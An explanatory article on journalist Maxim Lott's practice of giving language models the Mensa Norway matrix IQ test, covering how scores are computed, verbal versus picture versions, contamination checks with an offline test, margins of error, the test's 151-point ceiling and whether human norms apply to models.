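# Criticisms of Maxim Lott's IQ tests for AI, and his replies

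## How Maxim Lott gives a language model an IQ score

Since early 2024, the American journalist Maxim Lott has been giving an IQ test made for people to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Lott gives his main job as executive producer of Stossel TV, the video outlet of the journalist John Stossel. He publishes the scores on Tracking AI, a website he built to follow the political leanings of chatbots, and discusses them in his newsletter, Maximum Truth. News outlets report the scores, often stating what share of people the newest model has outscored. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how the model is tested and how its answers are turned into a score, and most of this is simple enough to check by hand.

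### The IQ scale and the matrix problem

An IQ score is a test result placed on a scale where the human average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and roughly 2 percent score above 130. To work out how many right answers earn a given IQ, the test-maker first needs the results of a human reference group, called the norms.

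The same answers can produce different IQ scores, depending on the reference group. *Why a Norm Sample Matters for IQ Test Accuracy* (2026), an article from RIOT IQ, which sells an online test, gives the example of the Flynn effect. Average performance on IQ tests rose by roughly 3 points a decade over much of the twentieth century, so a person who scores as average against norms from the 1940s would score well below average against people today.

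Lott's test consists of matrix problems. A matrix problem is a grid of figures with one missing, which the test-taker completes by finding the rule. Here is an easy one, made up for the purpose:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| ● | ●● | ●●● |
| ■ | ■■ | ■■■ |
| ▲ | ▲▲ | ? |

Each row uses one shape, and each box has one more of it than the box to its left, so the missing figure is three triangles. Suppose the six options are three circles, one triangle, three triangles, two squares, two triangles and three squares. A test-taker who notices only the shape rule or only the number rule still has three options left, and needs both rules to narrow them to one. Harder problems combine more rules or use less obvious ones, such as a figure that turns a little further in each box.

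The British psychologist John Raven designed problems of this kind in 1936, according to NetEase's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), a Chinese report on Lott's rankings. They are attractive because they require no vocabulary or general knowledge, only the ability to find a pattern on the spot, which psychologists call fluid intelligence.

### The Mensa Norway test

Lott uses a test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 percent on an IQ test. Anyone can take it for free in a web browser. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 matrix problems, each with six options lettered A to F, and a time limit of 25 minutes, or about 43 seconds per problem. The problems get progressively harder, but each right answer earns one point. There is no penalty for wrong answers, and Mensa Norway advises people to guess when they are unsure. The site only gives IQ scores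 between 85 and 145.

Mensa Norway tells visitors that the result of its online test is an indication of general cognitive abilities and "not a substitute for professional intelligence tests". Those who want to join must sit a separate supervised test, which costs 500 kroner. Mensa Norway's *IQ testing*, the page advertising the supervised test, describes the online one as similar, unauthorised and suitable for practice, but still "a good indication of your IQ level".

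Mensa International uses the Norwegian test, by permission, for its *Mensa IQ Challenge*. It credits the questions and scoring to Olav Hoel Dørum and offers the test "for entertainment purposes only". It also warns that people commonly get different scores when they take the same test at different times, for example because they are tired or hungry. Even a person's result is therefore a rough estimate from a practice test. Headlines that say a model has reached "Mensa level" mean that it did well on this practice test, which would not get a person into Mensa.

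### From the question to the count

In early 2024, Lott tried matrix tests on several models, and they all failed. He noticed from their answers that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread, so he described all 35 problems in words. He explains in his post *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) that he aimed for descriptions from which "a smart blind person" could draw the problems accurately. Tracking AI now has both a verbal version and a vision version, in which the model gets the original pictures.

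The model then picks one of the six options. CryptoSlate's news report *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* misdescribes this step. It describes the model reading a statement, choosing one of four answers from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and getting up to ten more chances if it refuses. Lott's site gives this procedure for its political quiz. It cannot apply to a matrix problem, which has six options and no statement to agree or disagree with.

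Lott then counts the right answers. Because every problem carries the same weight, a model that misses an easy problem and solves a very hard one scores the same as a model that does the reverse. This matters little for most of the test, since nearly every model on Tracking AI now gets the first ten problems right, as NetEase reported in September 2026. The models differ near the end, where the order of difficulty is not quite what the test-maker intended. Five models had solved problem 35, the last, but only two had solved problem 33.

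A model may answer the same problem differently from one run to the next, so Lott averages its scores over several runs. In March 2024 he gave each model the test twice. The site's later scores are rolling averages of the seven most recent runs. Lott now tests more than thirty models every week.

### From the count to the IQ score

The last step converts the count into an IQ score. CryptoSlate made a fair complaint in April 2025 that Tracking AI was not open enough about how it prompts the models and how it converts their results to the IQ scale, which makes the scores hard to reproduce. The missing information about the conversion, at least, is easy to fill in, because Lott had disclosed most of the method a year earlier.

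GPT-4 averaged 13 right answers in March 2024, and for 13 right answers the Mensa Norway scale gives 85, the lowest score it reports. Several other models did worse and so had no score at all. Lott noticed that each question was worth 3 IQ points at that end of the scale, and he carried on downwards at the same rate: 82 for 12 right, 79 for 11, and so on. At that rate a test-taker with no right answers would land on 85 − 3 × 13, which is 46. If the same 3 points per question hold all the way up, the whole conversion is a straight line:

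IQ = 46 + 3 × (number of right answers)

This formula is reconstructed from reported scores, and Lott's remark about 3 points covers only the bottom of the scale. Later reports can be used to test the rest. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* gives a count of 25 for o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and the newsletter What's brewing in AI gives its score as 120. NetEase gives three more pairs of counts and scores.

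| Right answers out of 35 | Score by the formula | Reported score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 64 | NetEase |
| 13 | 85 | 85 | *AIs ranked by IQ* |
| 25 | 121 | 120 | The Deep Dive (count), What's brewing in AI (score) |
| 34 | 148 | 148 | NetEase |
| 35 | 151 | 151 | NetEase |

The fit is exact except for o1, where it is off by one point. Either rounding or an average slightly below 25 would explain the difference.

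Under Lott's formula, a score of 100 corresponds to 18 right answers out of 35, so if the formula matches Mensa Norway's own scoring, the average person in its norms gets 18 right. Five more right answers raise the score by one standard deviation. Mensa Norway reports scores only up to 145, which a person reaches with 33 right answers, so the last two problems can't raise a person's score any further. Lott's scale continues to 151, and it also extends below the lowest score Mensa Norway gives.

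Lott acknowledged from the start, in *AIs ranked by IQ*, that scores below 85 were not "by-the-book enough for Mensa Norway", but he thought them worth calculating anyway. He pointed readers who wanted something more concrete to the number of right answers, which he printed alongside the scores. That is a reasonable answer, since the count does not depend on extending the scale below 85. However, it helps only readers who see the count, and news reports tend to report only the IQ score.

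The formula can also be used to convert small changes in score into numbers of answers. Seven runs of 35 problems make 245 answers, and each answer shifts the average score by three-sevenths of a point. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 in April 2025 and 135 in June, when Voronoi (2025) charted the rankings. That one-point drop amounts to about two more wrong answers out of 245. A year later, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150 for another OpenAI model. If that was also an average of seven runs, the model gave two or three wrong answers in all.

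### What a guesser would score

A model that guessed at random among six options would have a one-in-six chance on each problem, so it would average 35 ÷ 6, or about 5.83, right answers over 35 problems. The formula turns this into a score of 46 + 3 × 5.83 = 63.5, which matches the figure Lott gives for random guessing.

Lott asked his readers to treat 63.5 as the baseline, the score a model can expect from guessing if it understands that it has to pick a letter. A person who scores 64 on a properly administered test has solved some of the problems, but a model with the same score may have solved none. Voronoi's chart of June 2025 listed the vision versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-3 Think at 63 and 60. Both scores are about what guessing produces, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-4o was slightly better at such problems.

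Luck can lift a guesser above the baseline, so Lott had a computer simulate a million random guessers, each taking the test twice, and published the percentage of them that each model beat. GPT-4 averaged 13 right answers, or 26 out of 70 across two tests. A guesser would average between 11 and 12 out of 70, with a standard deviation of about 3, so GPT-4's lead of more than four standard deviations is very unlikely to be luck. An IQ score of 85 is poor for a person, but in March 2024 it was good evidence that GPT-4 could solve some matrix problems when they were described in words.

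### The scores since March 2024

GPT-4 scored 85 on Lott's test. While he was writing up that result, Anthropic released Claude 3, which scored just above 100 and became the first model to pass the human average on the test. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, reached about 120 in September 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 in April 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150 in April 2026. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the vision version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each answered all 35 problems correctly in each of their last seven runs, for a score of 151.

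After o1's result, Lott predicted that models would start to break 140 in 2026, The Deep Dive reported. GPT-5.4 Pro was well past that mark on the public test by that spring. Lott was less sure what the scores meant. His post announcing o1's score called the model a "BIG breakthrough in AI intelligence", but added the condition "if IQ tests say anything".

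## Checking how the questions were put to the model

A model can fail a matrix problem because it cannot find the rule or because it has misread the picture, and the score is the same either way. A test made of pictures therefore measures both how well a model reads images and how well it reasons. Lott raised this objection to his own first results.

NetEase recalls one of the stranger failures from Lott's picture tests of February 2024. Google's Gemini Advanced answered the first and easiest Mensa Norway problem with a string of equations of the form A + B = C, although the problem contains no sums. It is hard to tell from such an answer whether the model misread the figures or read them correctly and reasoned badly. Lott learned more from answers in which GPT-4 reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. Those answers led him to ask, in *AIs ranked by IQ*, how much of GPT-4's failure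 was "bad thinking" and how much was "bad vision".

### Replacing the pictures with words

Lott replaced the pictures with descriptions from which a blind person could draw them. Lifeboat Foundation's *AIs ranked by IQ; AI passes 100 IQ for first time* (2024), a repost of his article, likens this to giving blind people "special accommodations" in an IQ test. Earlier, in March 2023, a Finnish psychologist had given ChatGPT only the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test, according to NetEase, because it had no eyes, ears or hands for the rest. This avoided the need to describe pictures but left matrix problems untested.

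GPT-4 earned no score when the problems were given as pictures, and scored 85 when they were given in words. Misreading the pictures had evidently kept it from showing some of its ability. But it still got 22 of the 35 problems wrong in words, so misreading was only part of the problem.

Researchers at the University of Southern California tested models on their own visual puzzles. They suspected that the models were missing details such as colours or colliding lines, so they supplied detailed written descriptions. Many of the models still could not reason well about the puzzles, according to USC Viterbi's *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?* (2024). This supports Lott's guess that bad vision and bad thinking both contributed to the models' errors. It also counts against the suspicion that putting a puzzle into words always gives the answer away.

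### What a description can give away

Some descriptions do give the answer away, or at least a good part of it. Whoever writes one has to decide what the shapes are and which of their features to mention. A person looking at the picture has to do that alone, and in a hard problem it may be most of the work. Here is a problem made up to show the difference:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
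| ─ | │ | ┼ |
| ╱ | ╲ | ╳ |
| ○ | ┼ | ? |

The figure on the right is always the other two laid on top of each other, so the missing one is a circle with a plus sign inside it. Two people could describe this grid for a model in different ways. One might give each figure its usual name, and the other might list its parts.

| Row | Description by name | Description by parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a horizontal line; a vertical line; a plus sign | a horizontal line; a vertical line; a horizontal line and a vertical line |
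| 2 | a slash; a backslash; an X | a rising line; a falling line; a rising line and a falling line |
| 3 | a circle; a plus sign; ? | a circle; a horizontal line and a vertical line; ? |

A blind person could draw the problem from either description, given a note that every figure sits in the middle of its box. But in the description by parts, the third entry in each row joins the first two with "and", so a model can complete the last row by joining phrases in the same way, without considering what the figures look like. A model that reads the description by name has to work out that a plus sign consists of two crossed lines.

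Lott's standard was that someone could draw the problem from his description. This ensures that the description is accurate, but it could still give away the rule the model is supposed to find. Lott did print detailed examples of his descriptions, so readers could judge some of them.

A clumsy verbal description could also make an easy problem hard. People see at a glance that a figure is symmetrical or that two figures overlap, but a model given only text has to infer this from the description. Whether the verbal version overstates the models' ability therefore depends on how Lott worded each of the 35 problems.

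Comparing the model with people raises a separate difficulty. Mensa Norway presents its problems as visual patterns, so its norms come from people who looked at pictures. GPT-4's score of 85 means that it solved as many problems from verbal descriptions as a person with a score of 85 solves from pictures. Nobody knows how that person would score using the descriptions. An accommodation is supposed to remove a handicap and leave the rest of the task as hard as before, and confirming that this one does so would require giving the verbal version to people. Comparing one model's verbal score with another's is more reliable, since both models read the same descriptions.

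### The gap between words and pictures

Tracking AI's vision version gives a rough idea of how much the descriptions helped. In April 2025, CryptoSlate reported that OpenAI's o1 Pro scored 122 on the Mensa Norway test from words and 86 from pictures. At 3 points per problem, that is a difference of 12 right answers out of 35. The gap was much smaller on the offline test, Lott's unpublished set of questions, where the same model scored 107 from words and 97 from pictures.

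Other models showed the same pattern. GPT-4o scored 95 in CryptoSlate's report, and two months later its vision version scored 63, about what guessing produces. The ten highest scores in Voronoi's chart *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (June 2025) all came from the verbal version.

CryptoSlate suggested that some ways of training models on images might make their reasoning less efficient. A simpler explanation is that the models were still misreading the pictures, as GPT-4 had a year earlier. The written descriptions may also have made the problems easier. The two scores can't separate these causes, because misreading the pictures and getting help from the descriptions would both make a model do better with words. The gap seems to depend on the test as well as the model, since o1 Pro lost 36 points on one set of problems and 10 on the other.

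By July 2026 the gap had closed for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that the model scored 136 on the offline test and that its vision version did equally well. In September, GPT-6 Astra got all 35 Mensa Norway problems right from the pictures.

The objection about eyesight no longer applies to Astra's score. Astra worked from the same pictures as the people whose scores set the norms, lost no points by misreading them, and had no description to help it. This doesn't rule out that it had seen the problems before. The verbal format may even have become the harder one. The two entries that had solved problem 33 must be the two with full marks, Claude Fable 5.1 and the vision version of Astra. If Lott also gave Astra the verbal version, it missed that problem when it had to rely on his description.

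A model must both see the pictures accurately and reason well to get a high vision score, so a high score is evidence of both abilities, but a low score doesn't show which one is missing. For the same reason, vision scores can make reasoning appear to improve faster than it did. From o1 Pro in April 2025 to Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's vision scores rose by 65 points, from 86 to 151. But o1 Pro already scored 122 when the questions were given in words, only 29 points below the maximum of 151. The other 36 points came from closing the gap between the verbal and vision versions, probably in large part because the newer model sees the pictures more accurately.

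### The wording of the prompt

The instructions that accompany each problem may also affect a model's answers. Lott has published the instructions for his political quiz. They tell the model to choose only from the options given, encourage it to justify its choice in two to five sentences, and ask for the answer in bold. He settled on this prompt "after extensive testing" to find neutral wording that every model would respond to, because models can be "quite finicky" about what they will answer. When a model refuses a question and the site has to repeat it, the site records the refusal and uses the most recent answer.

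Lott takes the wording of prompts seriously, at least for his political quiz. But the explanation on his site covers only that quiz, so CryptoSlate's complaint that he doesn't disclose how he prompts the models for the IQ test still applies. He could resolve it just by publishing the prompt.

A reader could tell from the prompt whether the model had a chance to reason before answering. In early 2024, a model that had to name a letter before justifying it was at a disadvantage, because it had to choose without having worked anything out. The order matters less for o1 and its successors, which reason before they answer in any case.

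How refusals are handled also affects the score. A model that declines to answer six problems loses one right answer on average, or 3 IQ points, compared with a model that guesses, as Mensa Norway advises people to do. Asking again after a refusal removes this disadvantage, and it gives the model no unfair help as long as wrong answers don't also get another try.

### How much the set-up can change a score

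Recent tests of other kinds show that small changes to a question can still make the best models answer wrongly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 easy questions to 18 models. In one, the model is shown a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter in each word. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether a model that can answer such a question correctly will do so every time.

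*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam whose questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout. A model gets four tries at each question, or 16 per family. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time, but on average they got all 16 tries right in only 85.8 percent of families. The highest score on that measure was 92.4 percent, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

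If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors fall at random, its chance of getting 16 tries in a row right is 0.97 to the power of 16, or about 61 percent. The best models did far better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families, with few or none in the others. This is a problem for anyone who tests a model by repeating the same questions. If the model reliably fails one question, repeating it will produce the same failure and won't show whether a slightly different version would have gone better.

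These results don't transfer directly to Lott's test. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so their exam contains more questions that models get wrong than an ordinary set of easy questions would. Their strictest measure also treats a slip between two tries at the same question the same as a slip between two variants, so it can't isolate the effect of wording. They planned a category for analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", the type most similar to a matrix problem, but the finished exam has no questions of that type.

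The finding about pictures is more relevant to Lott's scores. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. So a model can get every Mensa Norway problem right from clean drawings of simple shapes and still miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. Astra's score of 151 shows that it can read the pictures in this test, which is all the score requires, but is weak evidence of how well it reads images in general.

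The software around a model can affect its score even more than the question does. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a model explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on this test with the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

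A gap that large is unlikely on Lott's test. An ARC-AGI-3 environment takes many moves, so a model that loses its earlier reasoning is at a serious disadvantage, while a matrix problem needs only one answer. Still, the example shows that a score depends on the set-up as well as the model, so it is useful to know what Lott's set-up is.

Lott's averaging over seven runs smooths out the variation in a model's answers to the same question. The results are fairly steady: o3 went from 136 in April 2025 to 133 at the start of July, when Electronics360 (2025) reported its score, a change of about one answer per run. But averaging can't correct for the wording of the questions. A chance slip in one run lowers the average by less than half a point, while a description that gives away the rule of a problem the model would otherwise miss adds 3 points to every run, and so to the average.

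The vision version is the closest Lott comes to checking his wording, because it gives the models the same problems without his descriptions. GPT-5.6 scored the same both ways, which is reassuring. Lott could check his wording more directly by having several people describe each problem without knowing the answer, then seeing whether a model's score depends on who wrote the description. For the vision version, he could rotate the grids or shuffle the six options, much as Kelly and colleagues varied their questions.

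## Checking for memorised answers, chance and the test's ceiling

Rotating the grids or shuffling the options would also help with a bigger worry, that a model may have seen the problems before. Language models learn from huge amounts of text and images, much of it from the internet. If that training data includes a test's questions or answers, which researchers call contamination, a model can score well by recalling answers that a person would have to work out.

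### A test anyone can look up

Anyone can view the Mensa Norway problems for free, and Mensa International offers the same test on its own site. Solutions are online too. NetEase published problem 33, which nearly every model gets wrong, with the letter of the right answer. Any model trained on web pages from after September 2026 may have that answer in its training data.

Warne (2026) explains in *IQ Test Questions* that makers of professional tests guard against this by keeping their questions secret, so whatever people find online is either practice material or a leak. *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results*, a psychologist's reply to a claim that ChatGPT had a very high verbal IQ, makes the objection to IQ-testing AI in general. IQ tests rest on assumptions about the test-taker, including how much of the test they have seen before, and a model may have trained on the questions. The post isn't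 aimed at Lott, but its objection applies to a free online test about as strongly as it could to any test.

Still, a model does not memorise everything that is online. The problems were already on the web when Lott began, and in early 2024 Gemini Advanced failed the easiest of them and GPT-4 got 22 of the 35 wrong. The verbal version gave some protection as well, since Lott wrote the descriptions himself and no model could have seen the problems in that form before. (He then printed some of them in his newsletter, so those are now online too.)

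The pattern of errors is also evidence against wholesale memorising. Nearly every model solves the first ten problems and very few solve the last ones, as one would expect if the models were mostly working the answers out. A model that had memorised the answer key would solve problem 33 as easily as problem 3. The pattern doesn't rule out that a model has memorised a few answers or been trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

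### The offline test

Lott responded to the objection by giving the models a second test. When o1 scored 120 in September 2024, he also gave it and its rivals a set of new questions that he had kept off the internet. *What's brewing in AI* explains that o1 might have trained on the Mensa test, which would give it an unfair advantage over older models. Every model did worse on the offline test, but o1 kept its lead. If o1 had been ahead only because it had memorised the answers, the lead should have disappeared. Based on both tests, *The Deep Dive* put AI's IQ somewhere between 100 and 120.

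Little else about the offline test is public. The Deep Dive wrote that Lott created the questions, while CryptoSlate wrote that Tracking AI "curated" them, so he may not have written them all himself. CryptoSlate also reported that there were 100 questions, but that number may be wrong, because the same article confused Lott's IQ test with his political quiz. Tracking AI averages seven runs, as it does for the public test, and reports the result on a scale where the human average is supposed to be 100. It is not known how the site converts right answers to that scale, and no published report mentions people taking the test. Offline scores can therefore rank the models, but there is no evidence that a model scoring 100 did as well as an average person would.

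CryptoSlate's report of April 2025 has scores on both tests for several models.

| Model | Public test | Offline test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | −20 |
| o1 Pro, verbal version | 122 | 107 | −15 |
| o1 Pro, vision version | 86 | 97 | +11 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | −31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | −9 |

By July 2026, offline scores had reached the level of o3's public score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 130, according to the Chinese report *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (凤凰网, 2026). Other strong models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 117 and 123.

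### Why the two scores differ

A drop of 20 points on unseen questions suggests contamination, though the offline questions may also be harder. CryptoSlate named prompt familiarity as one possible cause of the drop, and a year later, in its report on GPT-5.4 Pro, it described the offline questions as harder.

If two tests are properly normed, a difference in difficulty shouldn't affect IQ scores. People also get fewer of the harder questions right, so a test-taker needs fewer right answers for the same IQ. But if nobody has tried the offline questions on people, the scoring doesn't correct for their difficulty, and a model could score 20 points lower on them without having memorised any answers.

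The table is inconclusive about contamination. GPT-4o's scores are the strongest evidence for it, because the model came close to the human average on the public test but its offline score would mean pure guessing on the Mensa Norway scale. Yet a weak model would also have to guess if the offline questions were too hard for it. The vision version of o1 Pro fits neither explanation, because it did better offline. Perhaps the offline pictures are easier to read.

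Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, studied Tracking AI's scores from May 2024 to September 2025 and leaned towards the view that the public test was contaminated. First, older models held up well against newer ones on the public test but fell behind on the offline test. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because newer models have had more time to pick up the public questions, so contamination ought to help them at least as much. Second, the best public scores rose faster, from about 80 to 140, while the best offline scores rose from about 70 to 125. The difference between a 60-point rise and a 55-point rise is too small to be strong evidence.

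The gap has since narrowed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the versions that scored 136 offline, stood at 145 on the public test in September 2026, a gap of 9 points, compared with 20 for o3. Models may now depend less on familiar questions, or they may only have reached the top of the public test's range.

Lott could separate the two explanations by giving both tests to the same few dozen people. If they also scored about 20 points lower on the offline test, its scale would be too strict, and that would fully explain o3's drop. If they scored the same on both, contamination would be the more likely cause.

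Contamination can't account for most of the progress, even if remembered answers caused all of o3's 20-point drop on the offline test. Offline scores, on questions that were not on the internet, still rose by 20 points between April 2025 and July 2026, when GPT-5.6 matched o3's score on the public test. On that assumption, the public scores would have overstated the models' ability by about fifteen months of progress.

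### The price of secrecy

Because the questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether each one has a single right answer, how hard it is, or whether a verbal description gives away the rule. Jaš lists this lack of transparency among the data's weaknesses. Professional test-makers also keep their questions secret, but they publish how a human reference group did on them. Lott has published no such results for the offline test.

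The secrecy is also incomplete, because Lott has to send the questions to the company that runs the model, once for each of the seven runs. Whether the company stores them or trains on them depends on its terms and on the kind of account he uses. The damage would be limited, since the questions arrive without the answers. CryptoSlate reports that Tracking AI acknowledges that its precautions can't rule out indirect exposure or models having become used to the format.

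Fresh questions are an alternative to secret ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the company built a new version of a hacking test from software flaws that had come to light in the previous three months, because older flaws might have been in the model's training data. Lott could similarly replace part of the offline test every year and publish the retired questions, so that readers could inspect them while the models faced new ones.

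### Telling skill from luck

Lott's first tests, in which the models had to read the pictures, drew ridicule on a web forum. One commenter pointed out that GPT-4 had got 39 of 196 questions right, while guessing would average 34.23. The commenter thought the small lead might come from vocabulary questions, which suit a language model, but Lott had used matrix tests, which have no vocabulary questions.

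Luck is explanation enough. An average of 34.23 out of 196 means that a guesser had about a 17.5 percent chance on each question. The standard deviation of the guesser's total is then

√(196 × 0.175 × 0.825) ≈ 5.3

GPT-4 got 4.77 more answers right than expected from guessing, a difference of less than one standard deviation. A guesser would get 39 or more right about one time in five, so the result was no real evidence that GPT-4 could solve such problems from pictures. Lott would probably agree, since he wrote a week later that the models had all failed.

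That next post, *AIs ranked by IQ*, contains his comparison with a million simulated guessers. Nothing indicates that he made it in reply to the forum, but it was the right check. Only about 30 guessers in a million would match the 26 out of 70 that GPT-4 scored when given the questions in words, so that result is solid, although the same method shows the first result to be weak.

### The margin of error

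Scoring better than random guessing is easy, and the leading models did so long ago. Readers now need a margin of error, but Tracking AI doesn't give one. CryptoSlate pointed out in April 2025 that the site published its averages without standard deviations or confidence intervals.

A rough figure is easy to work out. Take a model that gets 25 of the 35 problems right, as o1 did, and suppose that it has the same chance, 25 in 35, on every problem. The standard deviation of its count in a single run is

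√(35 × 25/35 × 10/35) ≈ 2.7

At 3 points per problem, that is about 8 IQ points. A model whose true level is 121 could easily score 113 on one run and 129 on the next.

Some of this variation comes from the model itself, because language models generate answers from probabilities, as PsyPost notes in a report on another IQ test for AI. Lott said in 2024 that he repeats the test "to reduce variance". If the runs are independent, averaging seven of them divides the error by the square root of 7, which reduces an error of 8 points to about 3.

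However, all seven runs use the same 35 problems. A model that always solved the same 25 and missed the same 10 would get seven identical scores, and the average would look perfectly precise. But the model might score higher or lower on another 35 problems of the same kind, and that uncertainty would remain at about 8 points however often Lott repeated the test. Real models fall between this case and the one in the calculation, probably closer to this one, since nearly all of them get the early problems right and have trouble with the late ones.

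A steady score from month to month therefore doesn't show how well a model would do on a different test. Comparisons between models are a little safer, because they all face the same problems and an unusually easy set helps them all. Even so, each average has an error of 3 points, so the difference between two models has an error of about 4, and a lead of 3 or 4 points could be luck. This applies especially to the model in first place, because the top scorer among more than thirty has probably had some luck as well as ability.

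Adding questions would help more than repeating the test. If the offline test really has 100 questions, its error from the choice of questions is about 40 percent smaller than that of a 35-question test.

### The top of the scale

The public test has a different problem at the upper end. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reached 151 in September 2026, but Mensa Norway would give a person with the same answers at most 145. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* had already listed GPT-5.2 Pro above that limit, at 147, and remarked that fewer than one person in 1,000 has such an IQ.

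Remarks like that come from the bell curve, and near the top the curve turns tiny differences into dramatic ones.

| Right answers | Lott's score | People at or above that score, by the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 145 | 1 in 740 |
| 34 | 148 | 1 in 1,460 |
| 35 | 151 | 1 in 2,970 |

Each additional problem the model solves makes its score look twice as rare. Mensa Norway does not claim to measure anyone at the level in the last row. To check that level, a test-maker would need a reference group of about 3,000 people just to expect one person who reaches it, and far more to measure it accurately.

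In practice, problem 33 determines which models get the full score, since a model that misses only that problem gets 148. Two models solved it, and guessing can't explain their success, because the chance of guessing one problem right seven times in a row is about 1 in 280,000. Memorisation could explain it, because a model that remembered the answer would also give the same answer every time. Now that the answer has been published, it will be harder to tell whether a future model that solves problem 33 worked out the answer or remembered it.

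The formula used above also wrongly gives a perfect score of 35 out of 35 an error of zero. A model that could solve only 92 percent of problems like these would average an IQ of about 143 over many different tests, but it would get all 35 right on about one test in twenty. If this test were one of those, repeating it six times would not show that the score was too high.

The test can't measure any improvement above a score of 151. Jaš projected in 2025 that the best public score would reach 170 by September 2026, but that would take 42 right answers and the test has only 35 questions. The two leading models may differ greatly in ability, and next year's models may be far better than either, but their scores would all be the same.

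Lott acknowledges the test's ceiling on his own chart, where a vertical line marks the maximum score. Its label, translated back from NetEase's Chinese, reads "highest possible score on this test (for now)".

Lott's offline test was supposed to leave more room for higher scores, but models may be reaching its ceiling as well. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and a vision version all scored exactly 136 in July 2026. Averages over several hundred answers seldom match exactly unless the versions all miss the same questions or answer every question correctly. If they answered every question correctly, 136 would be the highest possible offline score, and neither of Lott's tests could measure how much better the next models are.

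## Deciding what the number means: human norms and uneven skills

If Lott's test had fresh questions, fair wording and plenty of hard problems, a score of 130 would be good evidence that a model solves matrix problems as well as a person with an IQ of 130. But most readers want to know how intelligent the model is. Whether they can infer that from the score depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its users think it measures.

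### What a matrix score stands for in people

Few jobs involve completing grids of shapes, but psychologists find these matrix problems useful because people who do well on them also tend to do well on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and memory. According to Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, Charles Spearman concluded in 1904 that a general factor, often called g, must underlie this pattern. If this factor exists, a test of one skill is also a rough test of the others.

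The SAT, an American college entrance exam, gives an idea of how rough. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the correlation between its maths and verbal scores at 0.72, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both scores were on the IQ scale, people with 130 in maths would have an average verbal score of

100 + 0.72 × 30 ≈ 122

Individuals would vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.72²), or about 10 points. So a maths score helps predict a verbal score, but some people with 130 in maths will have an ordinary verbal score. The post compares IQ to a "football quotient", a single score for football skill. Two players with the same quotient may be good at different things, but the number would still be a decent guide to who plays well.

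*Chapter 1 for Hive Mind* points out that a test score is only a test score until it predicts something other than test scores. In people, IQ predicts school results and job performance reasonably well, and these findings give a score of 130 its meaning.

### Why the meaning may not carry over

All of those findings come from people. This is the main objection in *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results* by Chris Chapman, a psychologist who used to practise clinically. Test-makers noticed differences between people and called what differed "intelligence". They wrote questions to measure it, kept the ones that agreed with other signs of it, and gave the finished test to thousands of people to obtain norms. No language model took part at any stage. If skills don't correlate in a model as they do in people, the model can score 130 without the other abilities that usually accompany that score in people.

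Chapman illustrates this with athletic ability. Marathon times and jump heights are sensible measures of it in people, but nobody concludes that an airliner is a great athlete because it covers 26 miles in three minutes at 39,000 feet.

The norms also reflect human limits. Chapman's main example is vocabulary, which indicates intelligence only among people with roughly similar exposure to words, whereas a model has read billions of documents. This is a serious problem for a verbal IQ test but a small one for Lott's matrix problems, where memory and time matter more. A problem that combines three rules is hard for a person partly because they have to keep all three in mind, while a model can write out its reasoning and refer back to it. Mensa Norway gives people 25 minutes, so some of the people whose scores set the norms presumably lost points because they ran out of time. The same limit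 would mean little for a model, because its speed depends on the computers running it.

In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines, written as an undergraduate project, that recognised a few common types of IQ question and guessed at the rest. It had no wider ability, yet it beat the human average of 100 on some tests. The models Lott tests are different, since nobody built them to solve matrix problems and they can do many other things. The program shows only that a score can be a poor guide to general ability, and researchers have to test language models to find out how far this is true of them.

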